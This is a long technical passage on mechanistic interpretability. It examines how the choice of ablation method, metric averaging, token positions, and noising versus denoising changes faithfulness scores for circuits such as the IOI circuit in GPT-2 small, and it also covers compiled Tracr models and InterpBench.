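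The original test treated each attention head at each token position as a separate unit. A Name Mover Head belongs to the circuit only at the last token, and a Duplicate Token Head only at the second "John". Counted this way, the circuit's 26 heads make up 1.1% of the units. The test mean-ablated every unit outside the circuit, including the 26 heads at positions where the circuit does not use them. Wang and colleagues computed the means over their three-name prompts separately for each sentence template and position, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a name in another. According to Miller and colleagues, each template contributed only about seven prompts.

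Several newer papers also subtract a baseline. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) both use a version of

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) ÷ (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the metric, C the circuit, M the model, and ∅ the model with every component ablated. A circuit that contributes nothing now scores 0, even if the ablated model still leans towards the right answer. Suppose, for illustration, that ablating everything left a logit difference of 1. The IOI circuit would then score 2.10 ÷ 2.56, or 82%.

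### Six choices in every ablation test

Miller and colleagues describe an ablation test by six choices:

| Choice | Options | Original IOI test |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, attention heads and MLP blocks, neurons, or learned features | Attention heads |
| What to ablate | Nodes, edges or whole paths | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Zeros, a mean, an activation from another prompt, or noise | Mean |
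| Token positions | All, or only specific ones | Specific ones |
| Direction | Ablate on the clean prompt or restore on the corrupted one | Ablate |
| Set | The circuit or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

A node is a component, and ablating it changes what every later component receives from it. An edge is the connection between two components, and ablating it changes only what the later of the two receives from the earlier one. A path is a complete route from input to output. Testing paths is the most precise option, but it is often impractical because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

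Some of the differences between the seven studies that Miller and colleagues compared are small. For example, an automated search method and a study of the greater-than task (the one about the war that began in 1745) differ only in that the first ablated edges and the second ablated paths.

### Changing the IOI test

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads, but their test left whole heads intact, including outgoing connections that the circuit does not list. The Previous Token Heads, for example, could still send their output straight to the Name Mover Heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated the unlisted connections instead, the scores rose substantially, to a median well over 100% when the test used specific token positions. Miller and colleagues find this concerning because this version of the test best matches the published description of the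 circuit. Presumably some of the unlisted connections work against the right answer, so removing them pushes the score above 100%.

Keeping only the selected edges can also lower a score. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used an automated search to find circuits for a copying task in five models from Pythia, a family of openly available language models. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when they kept every outgoing edge of the selected components than when they kept only the selected edges. The metric matters here too, because accuracy can't exceed 100% and so can't reveal a circuit that overshoots.

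Replacing the means with activations from individual three-name prompts lowered the IOI scores, but the drop was statistically significant only when Miller and colleagues ablated nodes, not edges. A mean averages over many names, whereas an activation from one prompt can carry information about a particular wrong name, which later heads may use. Variengien, one of the circuit's discoverers, also got a result that disagreed with the 87% when using a stricter method called causal scrubbing. Variengien attributed the disagreement to resample ablation being more destructive than mean ablation in this case, and to causal scrubbing selecting paths instead of nodes.

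Miller and colleagues also ran the test without distinguishing token positions, and the scores were consistently lower. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports a similar pattern for IOI in Llama-3-8B, where circuits that specify positions outperformed circuits that do not. But that paper compares different circuits, whereas Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit both ways.

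The score also rose steadily as Miller and colleagues used more prompts to compute each mean. They suspect that a mean over a few prompts still reflects particular names and pushes the model towards particular wrong answers, while a mean over many prompts only removes information. If so, the published 87% is partly due to the small averaging set, and a larger set would have given the circuit a higher score.

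The circuit's score also depends on the order of the names. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is Mary, the second name. If the first two names are swapped, Mary is still the answer but comes first. The circuit scored consistently higher on prompts where the answer comes second, and the published figure mixes the two orders.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. They traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt in GPT-2 small, and the circuits fell into two clean clusters according to name order. Name Mover Head 9.9 took part in both but received different signals. When the answer came second, four earlier heads marked it as the second item in a pair, and 9.9 attended to the name with that mark. When the answer came first, this cue was unavailable,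 and 9.9 relied on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote the descriptions of these signals, and Franco and colleagues treat them as suggestive. Still, a single circuit for both orders could easily fit one mechanism better than the other.

### Averaging before or after dividing

The published score divides one average by another. A researcher could instead calculate a percentage for each prompt and then average the percentages. The two procedures sound interchangeable, but they can disagree widely even with two prompts:

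| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model's logit difference | 4 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| Circuit's logit difference | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Circuit ÷ model | 75% | 200% | 137.5% |

The ratio of the means is 2 ÷ 2.25, or 89%, which suggests that the circuit falls slightly short. The mean of the ratios is 137.5%, which suggests that it overshoots. The difference lies in the weights. The ratio of the means is also an average of 75% and 200%, but it weights each prompt by the full model's logit difference:

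(4 × 75% + 0.5 × 200%) ÷ 4.5 = 89%

Prompt 2 therefore counts for a ninth of the total but for half in the mean of the ratios. On the real IOI prompts, Miller and colleagues also got substantially higher scores by averaging the percentages.

Researchers still use both formulas. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* divides one average by another. *The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of how language models check arithmetic, averages the prompts' percentages and adds edges to a circuit until that average is between 99% and 101%. A circuit that scored 50% on half of the prompts and 150% on the other half would meet that target.

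Averaging percentages becomes unstable when the model barely prefers one answer. If the full model's logit difference on prompt 2 were 0.005, the circuit's value of 1 would count as 20,000%. The mean of the ratios would be about 10,000%, while the ratio of the means would be 99.9%. Miller and colleagues found outliers of tens of thousands of percent among the IOI prompts. Small denominators are unsurprising there, since GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name on 0.7% of prompts and probably comes close to a tie on others.

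Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, examined these extreme scores. In one of their tasks, GPT-2 small had to choose a singular or plural verb to match a subject. They found a separate circuit for each prompt, so that each circuit had to fit only one prompt. Most prompts in their main example scored well, but on one, the gap between the circuit's effect and the model's was up to 20 times the model's effect. Scores tended to be poor on prompts where the model's effect was small, even though the gap before dividing by the model's effect tended to be larger where that effect was large. These trends also held for IOI and the greater-than task, and in a second model.

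Wu and colleagues conclude that extreme percentages usually come from the division and don't indicate a bad circuit. They recommend the ratio of the means, partly because it gives little weight to prompts with small effects, and partly because most search methods also average a component's effect over all prompts before deciding whether to include it. However, the score then mostly reflects prompts on which the model is already confident. If the model uses a different mechanism when it is uncertain, that mechanism will have little effect on the score.

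### A circuit that is faithful on average

Near-zero denominators explain the outliers better than they explain the rest of the spread. Miller and colleagues also report the interquartile range, which spans the middle half of the prompts and which a few outliers barely affect. For the IOI circuit, this range was as wide as 50 percentage points, so although the circuit matches the model on average, it doesn't match it on many individual prompts.

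The ratio of the means can hide such mismatches completely. If the circuit in the example had logit differences of 0 and 4.5 instead of 3 and 1, it would fail on the first prompt and overshoot ninefold on the second, but its score would be 4.5 ÷ 4.5, or exactly 100%. Miller and colleagues therefore want researchers to report the worst case as well as the average. They point out that if a circuit has a large spread, its good average may be partly due to errors that cancel out.

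uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for worst cases with a metric that involves no division by the model's effect. They combined 1,000 clean IOI prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones, ablated everything outside the circuit by resampling, and measured the KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's next-token distributions. It averaged 5.15 over the million pairs and reached 14.64 in the worst. The worst pairs often involved a kiss or a necklace. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active only in romantic contexts.

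This was a harder test than the original. A clean prompt and its corrupted partner could differ in the object and the place as well as the names, so the replacement activations carried more wrong information. KL divergence also counts changes in the probability of every word in the vocabulary, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean that the circuit predicts the wrong name. But the greater-than circuit did much better under the same procedure, and agreed with the model on the most likely answer even in its ten worst cases. The method therefore doesn't inevitably produce large failures on individual prompts.

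*Query Circuits* (2025) proposes a score for single prompts that treats overshooting as an error and can't explode:

score = 1 − min(|model − circuit| ÷ |model − model on corrupted prompt|, 1)

If the corrupted prompts in the two-prompt example have a logit difference of 0, the circuit scores 1 − 1/4, or 75%, on the first prompt. On the second, its error of 0.5 equals the model's whole effect, so it scores 0. The average is 37.5%, a third score from the same four numbers.

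Whether overshooting should count as an error depends on the purpose of the circuit. For this reason, *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, splits faithfulness into two measures. The first measures how well a circuit performs the task, and the second measures how far its behaviour departs from the model's in either direction. A circuit that scores 150% does well on the first measure and badly on the second. The second measure suits researchers who want to explain what the model does.

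### Two other circuits

Miller and colleagues repeated some of these comparisons on a circuit that completes documentation for Python functions, in a small model with four layers of attention heads and no MLP blocks. The documentation describes a function's parameters in order, and the model has to name the next one. The circuit's discoverers had resampled the nodes outside the circuit and counted how often the right name received the highest logit. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, mean ablation gave much higher scores than resampling. The circuit would therefore have looked worse in the original study if its discoverers had resampled edges, and perhaps better if they had used mean ablation.

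Distinguishing token positions considerably lowered the documentation circuit's score, although it had raised the IOI circuit's score. Miller and colleagues infer that the documentation circuit performs significant computation at positions missing from its published description.

Their third case is a circuit in Pythia-2.8B for recalling whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. Under mean ablation, the fully ablated model was right about 33% of the time, as expected from guessing. Under resample ablation, both the fully ablated model and the circuit scored 0%, because the corrupted prompt always named an athlete from a different sport and the resampled activations therefore supported a wrong answer. Replacing activations with ones that carry no information is thus very different from replacing them with ones that carry wrong information. This doesn't refute the original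 study, which aimed to find where the model recalls the fact and did not claim to have a complete circuit.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends mean ablation on related grounds. It argues that mean ablation may push a network off-distribution, but that this should harm performance much more often than it helps, so the test is unlikely to inflate a circuit's score. The higher scores under mean ablation in these three cases don't contradict this, since resampling may be the harder test. The IOI circuit's scores above 100% are harder to reconcile with the argument, because they show that ablating more of a network can increase its preference for the right answer.

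### Whether a clear question settles the choice

One could reply that the tests disagree because they measure different things, and that a clearly stated question determines the right ablation. A researcher who wants to find everything the model needs to produce the behaviour from scratch would use zeros, which also remove the information that a name should come next. Means over similar prompts preserve that information, so they suit a researcher who wants to find what selects the right name once the context calls for one. Miller and colleagues largely agree, and make the same point with small transformers whose algorithm they know exactly.

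The reply also settles the choice between nodes and edges, and between all positions and specific ones. If the claim is that certain connections at certain positions perform the task, the test should keep those and ablate the rest. For the IOI circuit, that test gives a median well over 100%. The two tests disagree because they test different claims, and the reassuring 87% came from testing a looser claim than the one Wang and colleagues drew in their diagram.

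The reply works reasonably well for averaging. The ratio of the means measures how much of the total logit difference the circuit recovers. The mean of the ratios measures what share it recovers on a typical prompt, though near-ties can make this estimate unreliable. Both measures have a clear meaning, so a researcher has to choose one and say which was used.

Mean ablation and resampling can give different results even when both are used to estimate how the circuit behaves when the rest of the network carries no information about the prompt's names. One way to estimate this is to resample many times and average the outputs. Mean ablation averages the activations first and runs the network once. This takes less computation but is not equivalent, because networks are not linear. Suppose a later neuron outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, and the ablated component sends it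 +1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the other half. The mean input is 0, so the neuron outputs 0 under mean ablation. Under repeated resampling it outputs 1 half of the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.5. A single resampled prompt gives 1 or 0, so it does not match the average either.

The effect of the averaging set's size is easier to interpret. No sensible question about the IOI circuit requires a mean over seven prompts per template, so the rise in the score with more prompts reflects estimation error. Adding prompts until the score stops changing fixes this.

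The reply also does not specify which prompts the question covers. "Does this circuit perform the IOI task?" covers both name orders, and prompts about kisses and necklaces as well as drinks. A researcher could narrow the question to one order or one kind of object, but would first need to know that these differences matter. Miller and colleagues found the gap between the name orders only by scoring them separately.

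## Compiled transformers whose algorithm is known

Nobody has an independently verified answer for the IOI circuit, so when two ablation tests disagree, researchers have nothing to check them against. They can get such an answer by building the network themselves. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The network needs no training, and its algorithm is known before anyone tests it. Even in these compiled networks, zero ablation and resample ablation disagree about which connections are necessary.

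### From a program to weights

Tracr compiles programs written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Operations that treat each position separately become MLP blocks, and operations that select some positions and average over them become attention heads. The compiler gives every variable its own dimensions of the residual stream and places each block after the ones it depends on.

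The main example, which later papers call X-Proportion, outputs at each position the share of characters so far that are "x". The program has three lines:

1. `is_x = (tokens == "x")` marks a position with 1 if its character is "x" and with 0 otherwise. This becomes the MLP block of the first layer.
2. `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones.
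3. `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` averages the marks over the selected positions. Lines 2 and 3 together become the attention head of the second layer.

For the input "xacx", the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The network also contains a head in the first layer and an MLP block in the second, but neither does anything.

### One edge with two verdicts

The working head needs the marks, which come from the MLP block, and the position numbers, which come directly from the input embedding. The embedding also contains the characters, but the head doesn't use them. The edge from the input to the head therefore contributes only positional information, which is the same for every input.

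Suppose an experimenter replaces the activation on this edge with zeros. With nothing to distinguish the positions, the head should attend to all of them equally. The compiled network puts a start marker before the text, so "xacx" occupies five positions, two of which contain an "x". The output should then be 2/5 everywhere, which is wrong at every position, so the edge counts as necessary.

If the experimenter instead uses the activation from another input of the same length, such as "caxa", the position numbers are identical, so the head works as before and the output is still 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The test then classifies the edge as unnecessary.

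The other three edges matter in both experiments: input to MLP block, MLP block to head, and head to output. The results differ only in whether finding the positions counts as part of the task. Miller and colleagues conclude that defining a correct circuit requires specifying the ablation and the metric as well as a set of prompts.

### Three search algorithms that appeared to fail

This ambiguity had already affected an evaluation. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, used two compiled models, X-Proportion and one that reverses a list, to compare three ways of finding circuits automatically:

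- **ACDC** (Automatic Circuit Discovery) works backwards from the output, ablating one edge at a time. It removes an edge permanently if doing so changes the output by less than a chosen threshold.
- **Subnetwork Probing** uses gradient descent to learn which components to ablate, trading the number ablated against the change in the output.
- **Head Importance Scoring** estimates each component's effect from gradients, without ablating anything, and keeps the components with the highest scores.

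Each method can produce larger or smaller circuits. The experimenters plotted the share of correct edges found against the share of incorrect edges included, and measured the area under the curve. An area of 1 means perfect recovery, and guessing gives about 0.5.

| Model | Replacement used in the search | ACDC | Subnetwork Probing | Head Importance Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Proportion | Another input's activation | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.679 |
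| X-Proportion | Zeros | 1.000 | 0.829 | 0.679 |
| Reverse | Another input's activation | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.577 |
| Reverse | Zeros | 1.000 | 0.801 | 0.577 |

When ACDC replaced activations with those from other inputs (resample ablation), it did worse than guessing on a network that reverses a list. But the reference circuits contained the edges needed under zero ablation, so a search using resample ablation was penalized for omitting edges that had no effect under that method. When Miller and colleagues used the edges needed under resample ablation as the reference, all three methods recovered both circuits perfectly.

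Miller and colleagues changed both the reference and what is selected for Subnetwork Probing and Head Importance Scoring. These two methods originally selected components and then included every edge between them, which can make a perfect score impossible. The adapted versions select edges instead. ACDC already selected edges, so its results are the clearest evidence that the reference was at fault.

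Conmy and colleagues had noticed part of the problem. They report that they had to randomise the positional information in the corrupted inputs for ACDC to find components that depend only on position. Patching can detect these components once position varies between inputs.

A mismatch like this is much harder to notice in a trained model. Conmy and colleagues also tested ACDC against the published IOI circuit and, using resampling, ACDC scored 0.869. Wang and colleagues had validated that circuit by mean ablation, so some of the shortfall may come from the reference circuit, but nobody can tell how much without a program to inspect.

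### What a replacement value deletes and adds

Position is a simple case of information that some replacement values delete and others keep.

| Replacement | Deletes | Keeps | May add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Everything in the activation | Nothing | A value that later components never normally receive |
| Mean | What varies among the averaged prompts | What those prompts share | A blend that matches no real prompt |
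| Another prompt's activation | What differs between the two prompts | What the two prompts share | Specific false information |

The last column is a problem when researchers treat a drop in performance as a measure of the lost information's value. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates the two effects, calling them deletion and spoofing. Spoofing can make the model treat a prompt as a different one. It can also give later components contradictory signals unlike any they encountered in training, so that they stop working normally.

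Their example is a model that chooses between two labels and relies entirely on one component. If the component's information is missing, a sensible model gives each label a probability of 50%, and the KL divergence from its original output, which gave one label a probability of 100%, is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the experimenter instead inserts the activation from a prompt with the other label, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 100% and the divergence is infinite. The original information is equally absent in both cases. The same distinction explains why the fully ablated model in the task about athletes' sports performed at chance under mean ablation but was always wrong under resampling.

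Experimenters can reduce spoofing by resampling from a closely matched prompt, such as the same IOI sentence with new names. But many tasks have no natural matched prompt, and a matched replacement depends on the original prompt, so it may carry information about it. Mean activations can also carry this information. If only one prompt in a dataset has a twentieth token, the mean activation at that position is that prompt's own activation. Li and Janson avoid this by pooling the later positions.

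### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson propose to measure deletion alone, as far as possible, by choosing the constant that does the least harm:

a* = argmin over a of [average over x of L(M(x; A := a), M(x))]

Here x is a prompt, M(x) is the model's normal output, and M(x; A := a) is its output when component A is set to a. The loss L, usually the KL divergence, measures how far apart the two outputs are. The component's importance is the average loss at a*. No formula gives a* directly, so Li and Janson start from the mean activation and improve it by gradient descent.

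Li and Janson chose a* because it gives the lowest average loss of any replacement that carries no information about the current prompt. By definition, no other constant, such as zero or the mean, has a lower average loss. An activation from a randomly chosen prompt can't have a lower expected loss either, because that loss is an average over the values the activation might take, and an average can't be lower than the minimum. Since all these replacements completely delete the component's information about the prompt, Li and Janson attribute any loss above the minimum to spoofing.

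The neuron from the earlier example turns negative inputs into 0 and receives +1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the other half. Replacing its input with the mean, 0, or with a randomly resampled value gives its output an average squared error of 0.5. Replacing the input with the constant 0.5 halves the error to 0.25. If the rest of the network were linear, the mean would be the best constant for squared error.

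#### How much the choice changes

Li and Janson ablated each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on the IOI task and measured the resulting KL divergence. The middle column below shows the loss under optimal ablation as a share of the loss under each alternative, for the median component. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of components agrees with the ranking from matched prompts.

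| Replacement | Optimal loss as a share of this loss | Rank correlation with matched prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean over IOI prompts | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Random IOI prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Matched prompt with new names | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

They attribute more than four fifths of the median component's apparent importance under random resampling to spoofing. Optimal ablation's agreement with matched prompts is encouraging because experimenters choose those prompts to avoid confusing the model, while optimal ablation doesn't need them.

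Small circuits also have lower loss under optimal ablation. At 1,000 edges, the best IOI circuit that Li and Janson found under optimal ablation had 32% less loss than the best under matched prompts, 62% less than under mean ablation and 88% less than under random resampling. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand also did well under optimal ablation, where the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss. Under the other ablations, automated searches found smaller circuits with 84% to 85% less loss than the handmade one. Li and Janson take this as a sign that spoofing had raised a good circuit's loss under the other ablations.

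They also repeated causal tracing in GPT-2 XL, replacing the subject's embeddings with an optimal constant instead of adding noise. The constant reduced the average probability of the right answer from 30.6% to 8.7%, whereas noise reduced it to 12.3%. Although the constant was chosen to do the least harm, it did more harm than noise, presumably because noise lets some information about the subject through. The results with the constant were also more sharply localised. At the last token of the prompt, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while the highest peak with noise was 20.2%. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7%, compared with 7.0% with noise.

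#### Objections

Optimal ablation doesn't settle the dispute over X-Proportion. Li and Janson fit a separate constant for each token position, so the fitting could reproduce the position numbers that the head needs, which are also constant at each position. The edge would then count as unnecessary, as it does under resampling. A researcher who counts finding the positions as part of the task still needs to ablate with zeros or randomised positions.

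A more serious worry is that the constants, which are chosen to make the rest of the network perform well, may activate a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use for the task. Li and Janson acknowledge this but think that a model is unlikely to have many dormant mechanisms, because redundancy wastes capacity. But the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small includes eight Backup Name Mover Heads that do little until someone ablates the heads they back up. A low loss under optimal ablation therefore shows that the remaining components can do the task with suitable constants, but not that they normally do it.

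Li and Janson also concede that some spoofing may remain. If a component always conveys precise information about the prompt, later components may treat every constant as a definite signal, leaving no neutral value. The best constants also depend on which other components the experimenter has ablated. ACDC would have to refit them for every candidate circuit, which would take too much computation, so Li and Janson use search methods that learn the circuit and the constants together.

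One alternative is to train the network with dropout, which sets random activations to zero so that the network learns to treat zero as missing information. But this produces a different network, which probably spreads each computation over more components and is therefore harder to interpret.

### From compiled models to trained ones

Lindner and colleagues advise treating a test on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". Most weights in Tracr's networks are zero, and each variable has its own dimensions, whereas trained networks probably store many variables in overlapping ones. Attention in the compiled networks is all or nothing, and the networks compute definite answers instead of raising and lowering the probabilities of words. A search method could succeed by relying on these properties and then fail on a trained model.

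Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled networks more realistic by compressing the residual stream. The X-Proportion program worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with the original 14. A program for sorting numbers also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but the outputs of its layers no longer matched the original's. The compressed network had apparently started to store each item's target position as a single number instead of using a separate dimension for each possible position, so the sorting program no longer described it exactly.

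#### Training a network to follow a known circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained 86 ordinary-looking transformers to follow known circuits. Of these, 85 are based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified IOI circuit. They assign each component of the known circuit to a part of the new network. During training, they swap activations between two inputs in both networks and penalise the new one if its output differs from the known circuit's. They also swap activations in the parts that have no assigned role and penalise any change in the output, because those parts could otherwise end up computing some of it.

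The resulting weights look much more like those of normally trained networks, and the benchmark can separate methods that earlier tests could not. ACDC clearly outperformed the version of Subnetwork Probing that selects components. But the circuit is still known only relative to resampling. Gupta and colleagues point out that an unassigned part can still contribute a constant to the output, because swapping it between inputs changes nothing. Zero ablation would remove that constant.

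These networks also do not show which circuits a model learns when nobody prescribes one. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), which adds new models to InterpBench, states that there is no known established way to obtain unique or provably correct circuits for real transformers. Bayat Makou and colleagues also note the concern that results on synthetic models may not transfer.

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of model by running four search methods on ten InterpBench models and on four tasks in pretrained language models. They then paired circuits of equal size and checked whether the one with the better faithfulness score also did better on new prompts, measured mostly by how often it gave the full model's answer. The table shows how often the score favoured the worse circuit.

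| Replacement used for the score | InterpBench models | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Another prompt's activation | 8.7% | 18.0% |
| Mean | 12.0% | 27.6% |
| Zeros | 28.9% | 41.2% |

Errors were more common in the pretrained models whichever replacement was used, so a score that works well on InterpBench may be less reliable on the models people want to understand. The tasks and candidate circuits also differed between the two groups, so the gap isn't purely an effect of training.

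The rows are harder to compare. Geng and colleagues always judged the circuits' answers by resampling, which gives the resampling score an advantage. In InterpBench, training also prepared the networks for swapped activations but not for zeroed ones. This may help explain an extreme result from an experiment in which Geng and colleagues altered the known circuits by hand. On one InterpBench task, zero ablation misranked 71.7% of the pairs made up of the known circuit and an altered one. In the misranked pairs, the circuit it ranked higher matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often, on average, than the other circuit.

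Geng and colleagues attribute many of these errors to the replaced signals. They selected 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the full model's signals outside the circuits. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs, including on prompts not used to choose the signals. Because they tried up to 50 sets of signals per pair, the result shows that a suitable restoration usually exists, but not that researchers would know which signals to restore. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, reports several complementary checks instead of one score to address the dependence on ablation.

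## Removing versus restoring a component in the same circuit

Removing a component from a clean run (noising) and restoring it in a corrupted run (denoising) can disagree about its importance, even when both tests use the same two prompts and the same saved activations. Head 9.9 ranks first among GPT-2 small's 144 heads when researchers restore heads one at a time in a corrupted IOI run, but twelfth when they remove heads one at a time from a clean run. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact formula for the gap between the two measurements.

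### The formula for the gap

Let a be the clean prompt and a′ the corrupted one, and let M(a) and M(a′) be the values that a component M takes on them. Y(a) is the model's ordinary output on the clean prompt, for instance its logit difference. Y(a, M(a′)) is the output on the clean prompt when the experimenter sets M to its corrupted value. Then

noising effect = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

denoising effect = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

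Subtracting the denoising effect from the noising effect leaves the interaction effect:

INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

The noising effect therefore always equals the denoising effect plus INT. INT measures how much more M matters when the rest of the network is processing the clean prompt than when it is processing the corrupted one. The AND and OR networks from the start, plus a network that simply adds A and B, give these values when M is A:

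| Network | Y(a) | Y(a′, M(a)) | Y(a, M(a′)) | Y(a′) | Noising | Denoising | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| A OR B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| A + B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues take these quantities from mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that separates the routes by which a cause reaches its effect. Its name for the noising effect is the natural indirect effect, and for the denoising effect the pure indirect effect. It also defines a pure direct effect, Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′), which is what the clean prompt achieves when M keeps its corrupted value. The whole difference between the two prompts is then

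Y(a) − Y(a′) = denoising effect + direct effect + INT

For the OR network, this equation becomes 1 = 1 + 1 − 1. A and B can each produce the full output, so adding their effects counts it twice, and the interaction term of −1 corrects for this. For the AND network, it becomes 1 = 0 + 0 + 1, because neither part produces any output alone and all of it comes from the interaction. A noising score includes the whole interaction and a denoising score includes none of it, but there is no arithmetic reason to prefer either score.

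### Why any component can interact with the rest

Any component's output, h, can interact with everything that bypasses the component, r, because the residual stream adds the two together. For an attention head, r consists of the stream from earlier layers and the outputs of the other heads in its layer. Later layers receive only the sum, r + h, so their response to a change in h usually depends on r.

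Suppose, unrealistically, that the later layers square the total, and that r and h are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The clean output is (1 + 1)² = 4, each patched run gives 1, and the corrupted output is 0. The noising effect is 3, the denoising effect is 1, and INT is 2. If r and h rose only to 0.5 on the clean prompt, the outputs would be 1, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, and INT would be 0.5, so halving both changes divides the interaction by four. If the later layers doubled the total instead of squaring it, the outputs would be 4, 2, 2 and 0, and there would be no interaction.

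Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove the general version:

INT = (change in h) × (average curvature) × (change in r)

In the example, the second derivative of a square is 2, so the interaction is 1 × 2 × 1 = 2. In a real network, the two changes are vectors and the curvature is a matrix of second derivatives, averaged over the region between the four states. The interaction is small when the two prompts produce similar activations, or when the later layers are nearly linear over that region. It is exactly zero if either the component or everything around it stays the same between the prompts.

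They also measured the interaction in 129 compiled transformers and found it negligible in 99. This makes those programs easier to study but a weaker test of search methods, because noising and denoising give the same effects where there is no interaction. A method can't go wrong there by using one instead of the other, but it can in trained models.

### Two rankings of the same heads

Most search methods rank components by their effects and keep the highest-ranked ones, so the interaction matters when it changes the order. On subject-verb agreement, the rank correlation between noising and denoising effects was 0.996, so a researcher could use either. For the IOI task in GPT-2 small, with three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, the correlation was 0.509. For IOI in GPT-2 medium, a larger model of the same family, it was 0.15, so a component's place in one ranking is a poor predictor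 of its place in the other.

The values below come from 1,000 prompt pairs in GPT-2 small and are in units of logit difference. Ranks run from most helpful to most harmful across the 144 heads.

| Head | Group | Denoising | INT | Noising | Denoising rank | Noising rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name Mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
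| 10.10 | Backup Name Mover | +0.481 | −0.368 | +0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 4.11 | Previous Token | +0.001 | +0.451 | +0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Restoring head 9.9 by itself (denoising) raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than two thirds of the whole model's logit difference on such prompts. Removing it (noising) lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, because the rest of the network makes up most of the loss when it processes the clean prompt. Head 9.6 is also a Name Mover and the second most helpful head under denoising, but removing it *raises* the logit difference by 0.473. A researcher who relied on noising would conclude that head 9.6 works against "Mary", although it is one of the three heads that copy "Mary"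 to the output.

Head 8.6 shows the opposite pattern. No head is more necessary, yet restoring it does nothing. An S-Inhibition Head steers the Name Mover Heads away from the repeated name, but the corrupted prompt, about Gary, Nora and Naomi, has no repeated name and contains neither "Mary" nor "John". Redirecting attention within that prompt can't do much to raise the score of "Mary" relative to "John". The same limit applies to the heads that detect the repetition, which come one step earlier in the circuit.

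The published circuit has 26 heads. If a researcher keeps the top 26 heads from each ranking that Vaidyanathan and colleagues report, the noising list contains 19 of the circuit's heads and the denoising list contains 14. Noising leaves out head 9.6 and three Backup Name Mover Heads that denoising finds (9.0, 10.2 and 11.9). It also lowers the rank of other heads that it keeps. Denoising leaves out head 8.6 and eight of the nine Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token Heads, which make up nearly the whole stage of the circuit that detects the repetition. The ninth, head 5.5, is included at rank 19.

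The two Negative Name Movers and the backup head 11.2 are missing from both lists. They rank at the bottom because they lower the logit difference, and ranking heads by the absolute size of their effects would find them. The circuit's other 23 heads each appear in at least one list, which is a fair argument for running both directions. But the lists also contain 7 and 12 heads from outside the circuit.

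All these values are averages that hide a lot of variation. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompt pairs is larger than the average effect.

#### Trying to get rid of the interaction

Denoising scores contain no interaction, but they are an incomplete measure of what heads do because, on IOI, they miss the heads that detect the repeated name.

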